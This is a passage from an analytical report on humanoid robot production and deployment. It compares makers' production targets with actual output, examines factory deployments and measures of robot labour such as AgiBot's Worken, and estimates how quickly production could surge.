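Government demand could raise humanoid shipments and give a false signal of physical automation. Chinese customers placed more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) of humanoid orders in 2025, and Morgan Stanley told Chan that many came from state-owned enterprises, for use in power plants, data centres and entertainment. By comparison, IDC estimated worldwide humanoid revenue that year at $440 million. According to Yicai, IDC also credits local governments, industrial parks and state companies with supporting the market in 2026, and says government data-collection centres are an important destination for robots.

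Such orders can rise because officials want a domestic industry, even if the robots do no useful work, and can stop when budgets change. The data centres' purchases are more ambiguous. They will have been an early step towards physical automation if the recordings help developers train capable robots. Otherwise, the robots will have produced only data, and demand will fall once the centres have enough machines.

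Rentals make robots easier to try. Counterpoint expects special platforms to manage rented robots, and IDC found that users' acceptance of renting and subscriptions had doubled in a year. But rental firms buy ahead of demand, so shipments rise immediately if many of them expect a busy season of trade fairs and shows. A disappointing season could then leave them with idle robots and no reason to order more.

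In 2025, the Chinese government warned of a bubble because commercial use lagged far behind investment. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models that year, according to its industry ministry. Chibo Tang, whose firm Gobi Partners invests in robotics companies, told Chan that the uses were still too limited to support real mass production.

Strong company accounts would not rule out a bubble. TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026), citing the prospectus for Unitree's share offering, reports that humanoids brought in more than 51 percent of the company's revenue in 2025 and that its gross margin on humanoids and four-legged robots together was 60 percent. Unitree evidently earns high margins from customers who are mostly not replacing manual workers. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that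 Unitree's total revenue rose by 48.5 percent in the first half of 2026, while SAG estimated that its humanoid shipments rose by 170 percent. Slower sales of other products or lower humanoid prices could explain the difference, but the gap is another reason to look at revenue as well as units.

Politics could also hold down world shipments, even as the robots improve. TechRepublic reports that new American rules generally keep new foreign-made advanced robots from getting the authorisation they need for sale in the United States, and Chinese makers account for at least 95 percent of shipments.

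### Forecasts and how they fared

SAG expects shipments of about 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. Shipments would double every 16 months on average, which is slower than the recent pace. In April 2026, IDC forecast shipments of 510,000 in 2030, and by the end of September it had raised this to more than 750,000. Such a large revision in five months is better evidence about recent sales than about shipments in 2030.

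Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Morgan Stanley expected China's sales to more than double to around 28,000. Counterpoint counted 38,000 robots worldwide in the first nine months, 138 percent more than in all of 2025. If Chinese customers took 78 percent of them, the share IDC found for the first half, China had passed Morgan Stanley's full-year forecast by the end of September. TrendForce, another research firm, forecast in April that China's output would grow by 94 percent and in July that its shipments would grow by 107 percent (TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026)).

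An earlier TrendForce forecast was more accurate, partly by accident. I-Connect007's *Diverging Humanoid Robot Strategies* reports that the firm expected more than 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, an increase of over 700 percent. The total looks about right, because by Counterpoint's count makers need to ship only 12,000 more in the fourth quarter to reach it. But that growth rate implies that makers shipped only about 6,000 humanoids in 2025, less than half of Omdia's estimate. Actual growth will probably be between 200 and 300 percent. Estimates of 2025 shipments are so uncertain that a forecaster can badly misjudge the growth rate even when the 2026 total is accurate.

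Counterpoint's forecast of who will buy humanoid robots is the most relevant to physical automation. In January 2026 it predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18 percent in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year for the forecast to be right.

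## Humanoid production targets compared with output

Makers announce targets long before they ship robots, so accurate targets would give earlier warning than shipment counts. The share of promised robots built by the deadline measures a target's accuracy. Tesla built at most 5 percent of the robots it planned for 2025, while the three largest Chinese makers are on course to meet their plans for 2026.

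### Tesla's targets for 2025

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a humanoid robot in 2021. In April 2024 he expected the robot, Optimus, to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and to reach other companies in 2025. He then told shareholders to expect one or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. By July he had delayed both the factory work and the deliveries to other companies by a year, Morris (2024) reported.

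Tesla's targets grew in January 2025. It planned internally to build about 10,000 robots that year, though Musk thought it more likely to build several thousand (Electrek, 2025). He also predicted that output would grow fivefold every year until it reached 100 million (Fortune, 2025). In March he told employees that Tesla would build 5,000 robots in 2025 and that he hoped for 50,000 in 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

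Tesla fell far short of these numbers. It built a few dozen robots in 2024 and had built only a few hundred nearly eight months into 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025). Managers lowered the 2025 target to 2,000, and even that was in doubt, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025).

Hands were the main obstacle. TrendForce (2025) reported that Tesla accumulated robot bodies without hands or forearms. According to the technology news site The Information, a human hand and wrist can make about 27 different movements, while a robot arm that can make seven is considered agile.

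Omdia placed Tesla among the makers that shipped 150 to 500 humanoids each in 2025, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Omdia's market shares, which Robotics and Automation News published, give Tesla 1 percent of about 13,000 robots. Allowing for rounding in that share, both figures are consistent with Tesla shipping between 150 and 195 robots. In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

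### The production line at Fremont

In October 2025 Musk promised a production line able to make a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He was more careful about output, warning in January 2026 that early production would be "agonizingly slow", Fortune (2026) reported. In April he promised that production would start in late July or August but called the year's production rate "literally impossible to predict", because the line was new and the robot had 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

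Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May to free space for the Optimus line at its factory in Fremont, California. In its second-quarter update, Tesla expected Optimus production to begin later in the year. Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in volume because it had no supply chain, according to a transcript from AllMind.

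Optimus production seems to have risen quickly that summer. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can’t generalize*, summarises The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. These robots were not the version Tesla plans to sell, and it kept most of them for testing, training and data collection, so shipment estimates may miss them.

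On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that Optimus production had started at Fremont. The announcement describes an "Early Ramp" but gives no production rate or annual capacity (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026) and no orders or revenue (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). Musk told investors that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla eventually wants a second line, in Texas, to make 10 million a year. For comparison, it delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter.

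A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week. In early December Musk put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If "several hundred a week" means 300 to 500, output would have to double between five and six times in 16 months, or about once every three months, to reach 20,000 a week by December 2027. Worldwide humanoid shipments have recently taken six to eight months to double.

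*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that customers outside Tesla should receive their first Optimus robots around the end of 2027. Musk attributed the delay to the hands, durability and AI. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant wear, and the whole robot has to last longer than a month of use. Tesla is still changing the design of its AI and has no fleet of working robots to collect training data, as its cars do for self-driving.

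To get that data, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 300 to 500 a week, building them would take five months to more than a year. Much of the line's early output could therefore be used to collect data.

In April 2024, customer deliveries were expected in 8 to 20 months, and in October 2026 they were still about 14 months away, so the wait has hardly shortened. The most distant target has hardly changed either. EconoTimes reports that Musk expects 100 million humanoids by 2031, which is about when the fivefold growth he predicted in January 2025 would have reached that number.

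### Other American makers

Agility Robotics said in 2023 that RoboFab, its factory in Oregon, would be able to make 10,000 robots a year, but gave no date for reaching that rate. About 75 of Agility's Digit robots, and at most 150, were in commercial or pilot use by mid-2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). According to Unitree's share prospectus, Agility and Figure, another American maker, each shipped about 150 robots in 2025. Unitree competes with both companies, but its numbers are close to other estimates.

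Figure announced in March 2025 that the first line at its BotQ factory could make 12,000 robots a year. By April 2026 it had built about 350 of its latest model there. 1X, a Norwegian-American company that makes household robots, opened a factory in May 2026 designed to make about 10,000 robots a year. The company has more than 10,000 preorders, but nobody has independently verified how many robots it has delivered.

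Boston Dynamics, owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, began production of its Atlas robot in 2026. It has committed the whole year's output to Hyundai and Google DeepMind but has not disclosed how many robots that is. Hyundai plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

Used as forecasts of output, Agility's and Figure's factory capacities would have been too high by a factor of 30 or more. Neither company has strictly missed a target, though, because stating a factory's capacity does not commit a company to filling it.

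### Chinese makers

AgiBot built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th on 30 March 2026, about 3.7 months later, according to a report for Aichi Prefecture in Japan. Liao, in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*, interprets this as an early sign of mass production. Production did accelerate, since the first 5,000 robots had taken nearly three years, but the doubling of the cumulative total exaggerates the change. AgiBot made about 310 robots a week between those two milestones and about 400 a week from then until it reached 20,000 in September. The total had doubled again, but the weekly rate had risen by only a quarter to a third.

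AgiBot's rate in early 2026 was therefore similar to the rate The Information reported for Tesla in August, but unlike Tesla, AgiBot was selling its robots.

UBTECH is the clearest case of a maker beating its own plan. It aimed for the capacity to make 5,000 industrial humanoids a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, according to Interesting Engineering. It had sold 1,079 full-size industrial humanoids by the end of 2025. By Counterpoint's count, it shipped about 4,200 robots in the first nine months of 2026, most of them in the third quarter. If it keeps up that pace, it will pass 5,000 before the end of the year, and it is already shipping at a rate of more than 10,000 a year.

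The best available test of Unitree's plan combines it with those of AgiBot and UBTECH. The Aichi report puts the three companies' 2026 production plans at 30,000 to 45,000 robots in total. Counterpoint's estimates for the three add up to about 25,000 by September, excluding Unitree's third quarter. The companies should comfortably pass the lower figure and may come close to the upper one.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, aimed to begin mass production of its humanoid by the end of 2026, so its deadline has not yet passed. Lambert thinks the company is at least as far along as Tesla and has the same problems to solve.

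| Company | Date of statement | Promised | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2024 | 1,000–2,000 robots at work in its factories | 2025 | None doing useful work in January 2026 |
| Tesla | January 2025 | 10,000 built | End of 2025 | 150–500 |
| Tesla | March 2025 | 5,000 built | End of 2025 | 150–500 |
| Tesla | March 2025 | 50,000 built | End of 2026 | Perhaps 7,000–11,000 |
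| Tesla | October 2025 | Line for 1 million a year | End of 2026 | Mostly installed by October 2026 |
| Tesla | April 2026 | Start of production | August 2026 | Several hundred a week reported in August; official announcement in October |
| Tesla | September 2026 (press report) | Over 1,000 a week | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Tesla | October 2026 | 20,000 a week | Late 2027 or later | Not yet due |
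| Agility | 2023 | Capacity of 10,000 a year | None | About 150 shipped in 2025 |
| Figure | March 2025 | Capacity of 12,000 a year | None | About 350 built by April 2026 |
| 1X | May 2026 | Capacity of 10,000 a year | None | Deliveries not verified |
| Hyundai | January 2026 | Capacity of 30,000 a year | 2028 | Not yet due |
| UBTECH | By July 2026 | Capacity of 5,000 a year | 2026 | About 4,200 shipped by September |
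| AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH | 2026 | 30,000–45,000 built in total | End of 2026 | More than 25,000 shipped by September |

Tesla's output figure for 2026 is an extrapolation that assumes 300 to 500 robots a week from August to December, plus a few hundred from earlier in the year.

### Why makers overstate or understate

Investors are the most obvious audience for a high target. When Musk announced the plan for 10,000 robots, Tesla's car sales had fallen the year before and the company had stopped repeating its forecast of 20 to 30 percent growth. Investors also seem to tolerate missed targets. When The Information reported in 2025 that Tesla was far behind its target of 5,000 robots, traders bought the shares anyway, according to Sherwood News. Younger companies need money even more. Unitree applied in March 2026 to raise about 4.2 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange, and Agility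 is going public through a $2.5 billion merger.

Production targets are also aimed at suppliers. A company that makes gears or motors will not build a new plant for a customer who wants only a few hundred sets, so a robot maker has a reason to promise large orders before it can use the parts. Liao reports that AgiBot found no mature suppliers when it started and had to bring partners into joint development. If suppliers believe a high target, it may even help the robot maker reach it.

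Some makers have reasons not to publish production figures. A company that has missed earlier targets can avoid missing another by not setting one, which may be why Tesla's October announcement gave no number. Boston Dynamics has already committed its output for the year, so it would gain little from publishing a large number, and competitors would learn how fast it can build. Makers that sell to factories may also prefer modest plans, because a customer who has redesigned a production line around a robot will not easily forgive a late delivery. These explanations are guesses, since no company has said why it withholds a figure.

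### Which statements carry information

Building a plant costs far more than making an announcement, and Tesla also had to give up two car models to make room for the Fremont line. That was good evidence that Tesla was serious about production, but much weaker evidence of how many robots it would make. With most of the line in place, output of 300 to 500 robots a week would be only about 2 percent of the planned rate. An installed line sets an upper limit on output, but the slowest part to make or the least reliable machine can keep actual output far below it.

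Suppliers can reveal problems early because they see orders stop. In 2025, unnamed Chinese suppliers told the Taiwanese trade journal DIGITIMES that Tesla had halted production plans so it could redesign its Optimus robot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Optimus boast in doubt as humanoid robot production plans halted*. TrendForce noticed similar signs in the supply chain that July, half a year before Musk admitted that no robots were doing useful work. Signed contracts would be better evidence than anonymous reports, but companies rarely publish them, and Tesla's would cover only part of the robot because it makes many of the components itself.

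Audited revenue is harder to inflate than a count of robots, and it can be used to check one. Unitree's revenue in 2025 was 1.71 billion yuan, of which a little over half came from humanoids. The Aichi report puts their average price at 3.79 million yen, or about 177,000 yuan:

1.71 billion × 0.51 ≈ 870 million yuan

870 million / 177,000 ≈ 4,900 robots

Unitree reported more than 5,500. The two numbers differ by about a tenth, which exchange rates and rounding could explain, so the claim looks sound. Liao reports that Unitree's accounts also show that 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 came from research and education, and only 9 percent from industry. Revenue comes in after the robots are delivered, so it is better for checking last year's claims than for predicting next year's output.

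Capital spending comes earlier, because a company has to pay for machines before it can use them. Tesla's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 110 percent higher than a year before. But *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla lowered its full-year guidance from over $25 billion to over $20 billion in the same quarter's filing. Neither figure is strong evidence about Optimus, because Tesla is also spending on batteries, solar panels and chip manufacturing and does not publish the robots' share. If it did, a sharp rise in that share would be one of the best early signs of a real expansion.

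### Discounting a target by past performance

A simple way to use a company's announcements is to multiply each new target by the share of earlier targets that it met:

expected output = new target × (number built / number promised)

Suppose that Tesla built 300 robots in 2025. Against the 5,000 that Musk promised in March of that year, its ratio is 0.06. Applied to the target of 20,000 a week by late 2027, this gives

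20,000 × 0.06 = 1,200 robots a week,

or about 62,000 a year. That would roughly equal the whole world's rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, so even a heavily discounted target would be a large change.

The estimate depends heavily on which production target the ratio uses. The original plan for 10,000 robots lowers the estimate to 600 a week, hardly more than Tesla may be making already, while the later target of 2,000 gives 3,000 a week. If Tesla builds 7,000 to 11,000 of the promised 50,000 robots in 2026, the ratio for that year is between 0.14 and 0.22, which gives 2,800 to 4,400 a week. The 2026 ratio is probably the better guide because Tesla had no high-volume line in 2025, but it rests on press reports of a few weeks' output.

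All three targets for 2025 also share one outcome, so they count as a single observation, and 2026 adds a second. Two years of data are too few to tell whether Tesla's ratio is improving steadily or 2025 was unusually bad. A ratio from the prototype stage could also badly underestimate what a factory will produce once it works. AgiBot's output before December 2025, for example, would have been a poor guide to its output in the four months that followed.

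One company's ratio of output to target does not reliably predict another's. Applying Tesla's 6 percent to UBTECH's planned 5,000 robots would have given a forecast of 300 for 2026, and UBTECH had already made many times that number by September. The Chinese record probably overstates how well Chinese makers meet their targets, because it covers only the three most successful of more than 140. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the rest, and companies that fail tend to stop announcing targets.

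## What delivered humanoid robots do at work

In the best-documented deployment of humanoid robots, at a BMW car plant in South Carolina, the machines worked for about 1,250 hours over eleven months, compared with roughly 2,000 hours a year for a full-time American employee. A robot like that counts the same in shipment statistics as one that runs day and night or one that stands in a laboratory. Shipment statistics also don't reflect changes after delivery. In one company's tests in autumn 2026, new AI software more than doubled the success rate of existing robot arms.

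### Robots in factories and warehouses

Figure gives a detailed account of the BMW deployment, though nearly all the numbers are its own. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its Figure 02 robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The totals imply an average speed:

90,000 / 1,250 = 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

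The totals work out to three parts per car and one car every two and a half minutes. If the robots had to wait for the line, a faster worker would have had to wait too, so a person might not have loaded any more parts.

The 1,250 hours are about what a single robot could have worked. Figure tested its robots at the plant for roughly four months before full operation began, which leaves about seven months of full operation, or 150 weekdays. At ten hours a day, one robot would have run 1,500 hours. The deployment is good evidence that a humanoid can do a simple factory job for months, but it probably replaced only about one worker.

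In a statement about an earlier trial, BMW Group said that Figure 02 had successfully completed testing in real production, and a board member described the aim as finding possible uses for humanoids. Interesting Engineering notes that BMW has not disputed Figure's later totals, which is weaker evidence than a confirmation.

Agility's Digit robots, which mostly move containers in warehouses, have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Interesting Engineering. That is about 50 times the BMW total, or some 32 years of full-time work by one person. For a fleet of about 75 robots, it averages under 900 hours per robot since the first ones started. Estimates of the fleet run from 40 to 150 robots, so the average could be anywhere from 430 to 1,600 hours.

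In December 2025 AgiBot sent its wheeled G2 robot to a factory in Nanchang, in southern China. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that the robot passed through loading and unloading stress tests before it joined the production line, and that AgiBot delivered another G2 there in June 2026. That month, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that a G2 had worked in tablet production for almost three days without a break. That run was too short to reveal faults that stop a robot once a month.

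Counterpoint's figures for UBTECH do not show how many hours the robots work. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) lists two other factory projects, Agility's pilot at the farm-machinery maker AGCO and Xiaomi's use of robots in its own plant.

### What a success rate leaves out

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them.

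*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time in a proof-of-concept trial and that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

Whether 96 percent is good enough depends on those details. Suppose a robot handles 72 parts an hour, as at BMW, for ten hours. If 96 percent is the success rate for each part, the robot mishandles about 29 of the 720 parts. Fixing them takes a worker about half an hour at one minute each, but if each error stops the line for ten minutes, the shift loses almost five hours. If 96 percent is instead the success rate for complete kits of ten parts, the robot gets 99.6 percent of individual parts right and makes only about three errors a shift.

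Simulated tests leave out even more. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With a sample that small, chance could move the score by about ten points either way.

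A factory could not use a robot that fails two times in five. But the model had only five practice attempts at each task, while the robots at BMW and in Nanchang went through months of testing. If models that learn this quickly became reliable, giving a robot a new job would be much cheaper.

### Effective labour per robot

Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask makers how many robots are at work, how many hours they run between unplanned interventions, and what share of a shift they complete without a person controlling them remotely. Figures like these, together with a robot's speed, give a rough measure of its effective labour:

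effective labour = hours run × speed relative to a person × share of tasks finished unaided

Two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 robots can then differ tenfold.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run per robot per day | 20 | 6 |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of tasks finished unaided | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Effective labour per robot per day | 15.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Whole fleet, in workers on eight-hour shifts | 1,900 | about 190 |

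No factor differs by much more than three times, but the differences multiply. The formula also overstates fleet B's contribution, because it does not subtract the time people spend finishing the other half of its tasks.

### AgiBot's unit of robot work

AgiBot introduced a similar measure, the Worken, on 29 October 2026. Its press release calls the measure "a proposed framework" (AGIBOT, 2026). According to Yicai, the Worken multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a person's. Robots stored in a warehouse and hours under human control do not count. Peng Zhihui, AgiBot's president, told reporters that building more robots does not in itself add productive capacity.

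AgiBot has calculated Workens for robots that load and unload in Nanchang, guide passengers through security checks in the Guangzhou metro, and perform in shows at a theme park in Zhuhai. Of these three deployments described by Yicai, the theme park has by far the most robots (300) and the highest total (33,480 Workens), so entertainment accounts for the largest share of "productive work" in AgiBot's own figures.

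That total has no stated period, but the robots started at the park in late September, so it probably covers at most about five weeks. The total comes to 112 Workens per robot, so if a Worken equals an hour of human work, each robot did about three hours' worth a day.

The park also needs people to look after the robots. At first AgiBot had one attendant for every robot, and later one for every three. If attendants work eight hours a day, the hours compare as follows:

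Robots: 33,480 / 35 days ≈ 960 hours of work a day

Attendants: 100 people × 8 hours = 800 hours a day

The net gain is only about 160 hours a day, the work of 20 people. AgiBot wants one attendant for every ten robots by the end of 2026. That would cut the attendants' time to 240 hours a day and raise the net gain to 720, with no change in the number of robots or Workens. The number of robots per attendant may be a better sign of progress than the Worken, at least until AgiBot subtracts the attendants' time from it.

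O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, supports the idea but expects trouble with two of the three factors. Running hours can hide frequent help from operators, resets and pauses for overheated joints to cool. The comparison with a person depends on how narrowly the maker defines the task, since a person can handle a bin that arrives the wrong way round and a robot may not. It is also unclear what a fair comparison would be for a robot that dances.

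An audited measure of this kind would track physical automation much better than a count of units. The Worken is not yet audited, because AgiBot calculates it internally. The company may one day charge by the Worken, and customers would then have a reason to dispute inflated totals. AgiBot is applying to trademark the name, and a Tsinghua University professor has proposed a rival unit called the Woten, so several makers probably won't publish comparable figures soon. Shipment counts have the advantage that competing research firms already compile them.

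### Better software for existing robots

Robot counts could also fail to show a change that began with better software. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test for the data company Toloka, compared ways of controlling one model of two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, conventional control software succeeded 30 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, succeeded 90 percent of the time. An OpenAI employee also used Astra with a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was astonishingly good after five rounds, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

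Newer models have improved on this within weeks. The robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, while people record failed grasps and collisions. Astra's average success rate was 19.6 percent, and two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, reported a larger jump. His team's benchmark scores rose to about 99 percent overnight when it switched to Astra on the model's release day, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

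Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests in one index, which rose more than ninefold in three months after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. The index measures a system's odds of beating an older one, so this rise does not mean that robots can do nine times as much work. The latest odds, 104 to 1, mean winning 99 percent of the time, up from about 92 percent three months earlier. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent. This change is less dramatic but still fast, since the share had risen only eight points in the previous year.

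If an update raised fleet B's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 and its share of unaided tasks from 0.5 to 0.9, its effective labour would almost triple with no new robots shipped. But today's humanoid fleet is too small for such a gain to matter much to the world economy. Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to September 2026, according to Counterpoint. If all of them worked as fast as people for 20 hours a day, they would do the work of 135,000 people on eight-hour shifts, compared with some 350 million manufacturing workers worldwide.

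The 5 million industrial arms have more potential. If new software let each one do one more person's job, the gain would equal 1.4 percent of the manufacturing workforce. Most could not do this, because they are fixed in place with a tool suited to one task, and many are already busy. Better software would still make new robots more attractive to buy, so orders would probably rise within months. The robot counts would then show the expansion late.

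A larger idle fleet would make the problem worse. SAG's forecasts imply that makers will have shipped more than a million humanoids by the end of 2030. If the software is not ready, many may spend years in research, shows and data collection, and the shipment figures will seem to have wrongly signalled automation. A software update could then put them to useful work within months. A million robots working as fast as people for 20 hours a day would do the work of 2.5 million people on eight-hour shifts.

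### What would slow an update down

Software is still expensive to run. Toropov had to adjust the tests to allow for delays in Astra's responses, and each attempt cost about $5, as much as ten minutes of work by a person paid $30 an hour. Playground projects that, if progress continues at its recent pace, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. At that wage, a person who could do such a task in under 24 minutes would still be cheaper.

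Hardware is another limit, since software updates can't enlarge a battery or give a gripper a sense of touch. AgiBot's senior vice-president, Wang Chuang, said battery life and reliability are among the main obstacles to large deployments. Hands may be less of a problem than they seem. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), DeepMind's new model can control both Apollo 2's five-fingered hands and a pair of arms with simple two-finger grippers.

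Safety rules would slow the spread of robots into new jobs. Many industrial arms work inside cages, and a factory that changes what an arm does usually has to assess the risks again. Legged humanoids are harder to make safe because they can fall over when someone cuts the power. The public is also unpredictable. AgiBot had not expected children at the theme park to hug the robots.

New jobs also require integration work. Figure needed about four months at BMW to go from first tests to full operation, and AgiBot's robot spent time in stress tests before it joined the line in Nanchang. An update that makes a robot better at its current job would avoid most of this delay, so the first gains would probably come at sites that already use robots, where they are least likely to show up in shipment counts.

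Gains on benchmarks also don't translate directly into gains at work. A robot that fails 59 percent of the time is little more useful to a factory than one that fails 80 percent of the time. But at BMW's pace, lowering the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut errors from about seven a shift to fewer than one. If attendants did nothing but fix errors, each could then look after ten times as many robots.

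## Factories, parts and the time a production surge would take

If a software update made humanoids good at most manual jobs, employers would want far more of them than makers could build. Companies would first have to build factories and make more motors and gearboxes, and that delay would give advance notice of a surge in production. Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI is the most detailed attempt to estimate the delay. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Today's gearbox makers could supply enough gearboxes for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

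### Five types of robot

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of five types the world made in 2025, and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
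| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figures for robot arms agree well with IFR's. A slow-growing category can still include fast-growing products. Sales of robotic lawn mowers, for example, are growing by more than 300 percent a year, although wheeled robots as a whole are growing slowly. Growth in mature products can also speed up again, as it did for robot arms after a long plateau, when China expanded its factories in the 2010s.

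If the trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These numbers fit the doubling times only if they are cumulative totals rather than annual output. The 75 million humanoids in the same extrapolation may also be a cumulative total.

### How production responded to past shocks

These trends reflect present demand. To estimate what a sudden jump in demand would do, Denain and Rivière looked at how fast production of other complicated goods grew before and after a war began. They express growth as a yearly multiplier, m, which is 1.25 for growth of 25 percent, so the doubling time in months is

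T = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards:

Before: 12 × ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 37 months

After: 12 × ln 2 / ln 2.8 ≈ 8 months

| Case | Yearly multiplier before and after | Doubling time before and after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 → 2.8 | 37 → 8 months |
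| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 → 4.47 | 9 → 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 → 1.91 | 30 → 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 → 4.65 | no growth → 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 80 → 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 → 1.7 | no growth → 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the multiplier after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times the one before. A similar shock would cut the doubling time of quadruped production to between 5 and 8 months, and that of arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months. Applying the same arithmetic to the trends in the first table gives a wider range for those three, about 8 to 20 months, mainly because production of arms is growing slowly now.

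Synthetic rubber lies outside the range because the industry started from almost nothing. Even with enormous government funding, it took four years to build. The multiplier for FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, is surprisingly low given that production grew from workshop scale to more than two million a year. The figure probably combines military drones with a large civilian market that the war hardly affected.

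Four of the six cases come from the Second World War, when governments could order car factories to build tanks. Robot makers would have no such help in peacetime, but a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did. Denain and Rivière do not know which difference matters more. The wartime surges also ended abruptly when the orders stopped, so rapid growth in output does not prove that it will last.

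### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the best comparisons because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid. Factories in China more often take 10 to 12 months. In the West, a new plant takes at least two years, but a company can refit a car factory in 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

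Tesla's Optimus line at Fremont roughly fits this estimate. The start of robot production was announced less than six months after the last Model S and Model X cars were built. But Tesla's update for the third quarter of 2025 already described Optimus lines as "being installed", according to RoboHorizon's *Prediction Markets Give Optimus a 6% Chance of 2026 Consumer Launch* (2026), so anyone who noticed the installation would have had about a year's notice of the official start.

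To find the floor space that 10 million humanoids a year would need, Denain and Rivière start from Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will achieve 60 percent of the target:

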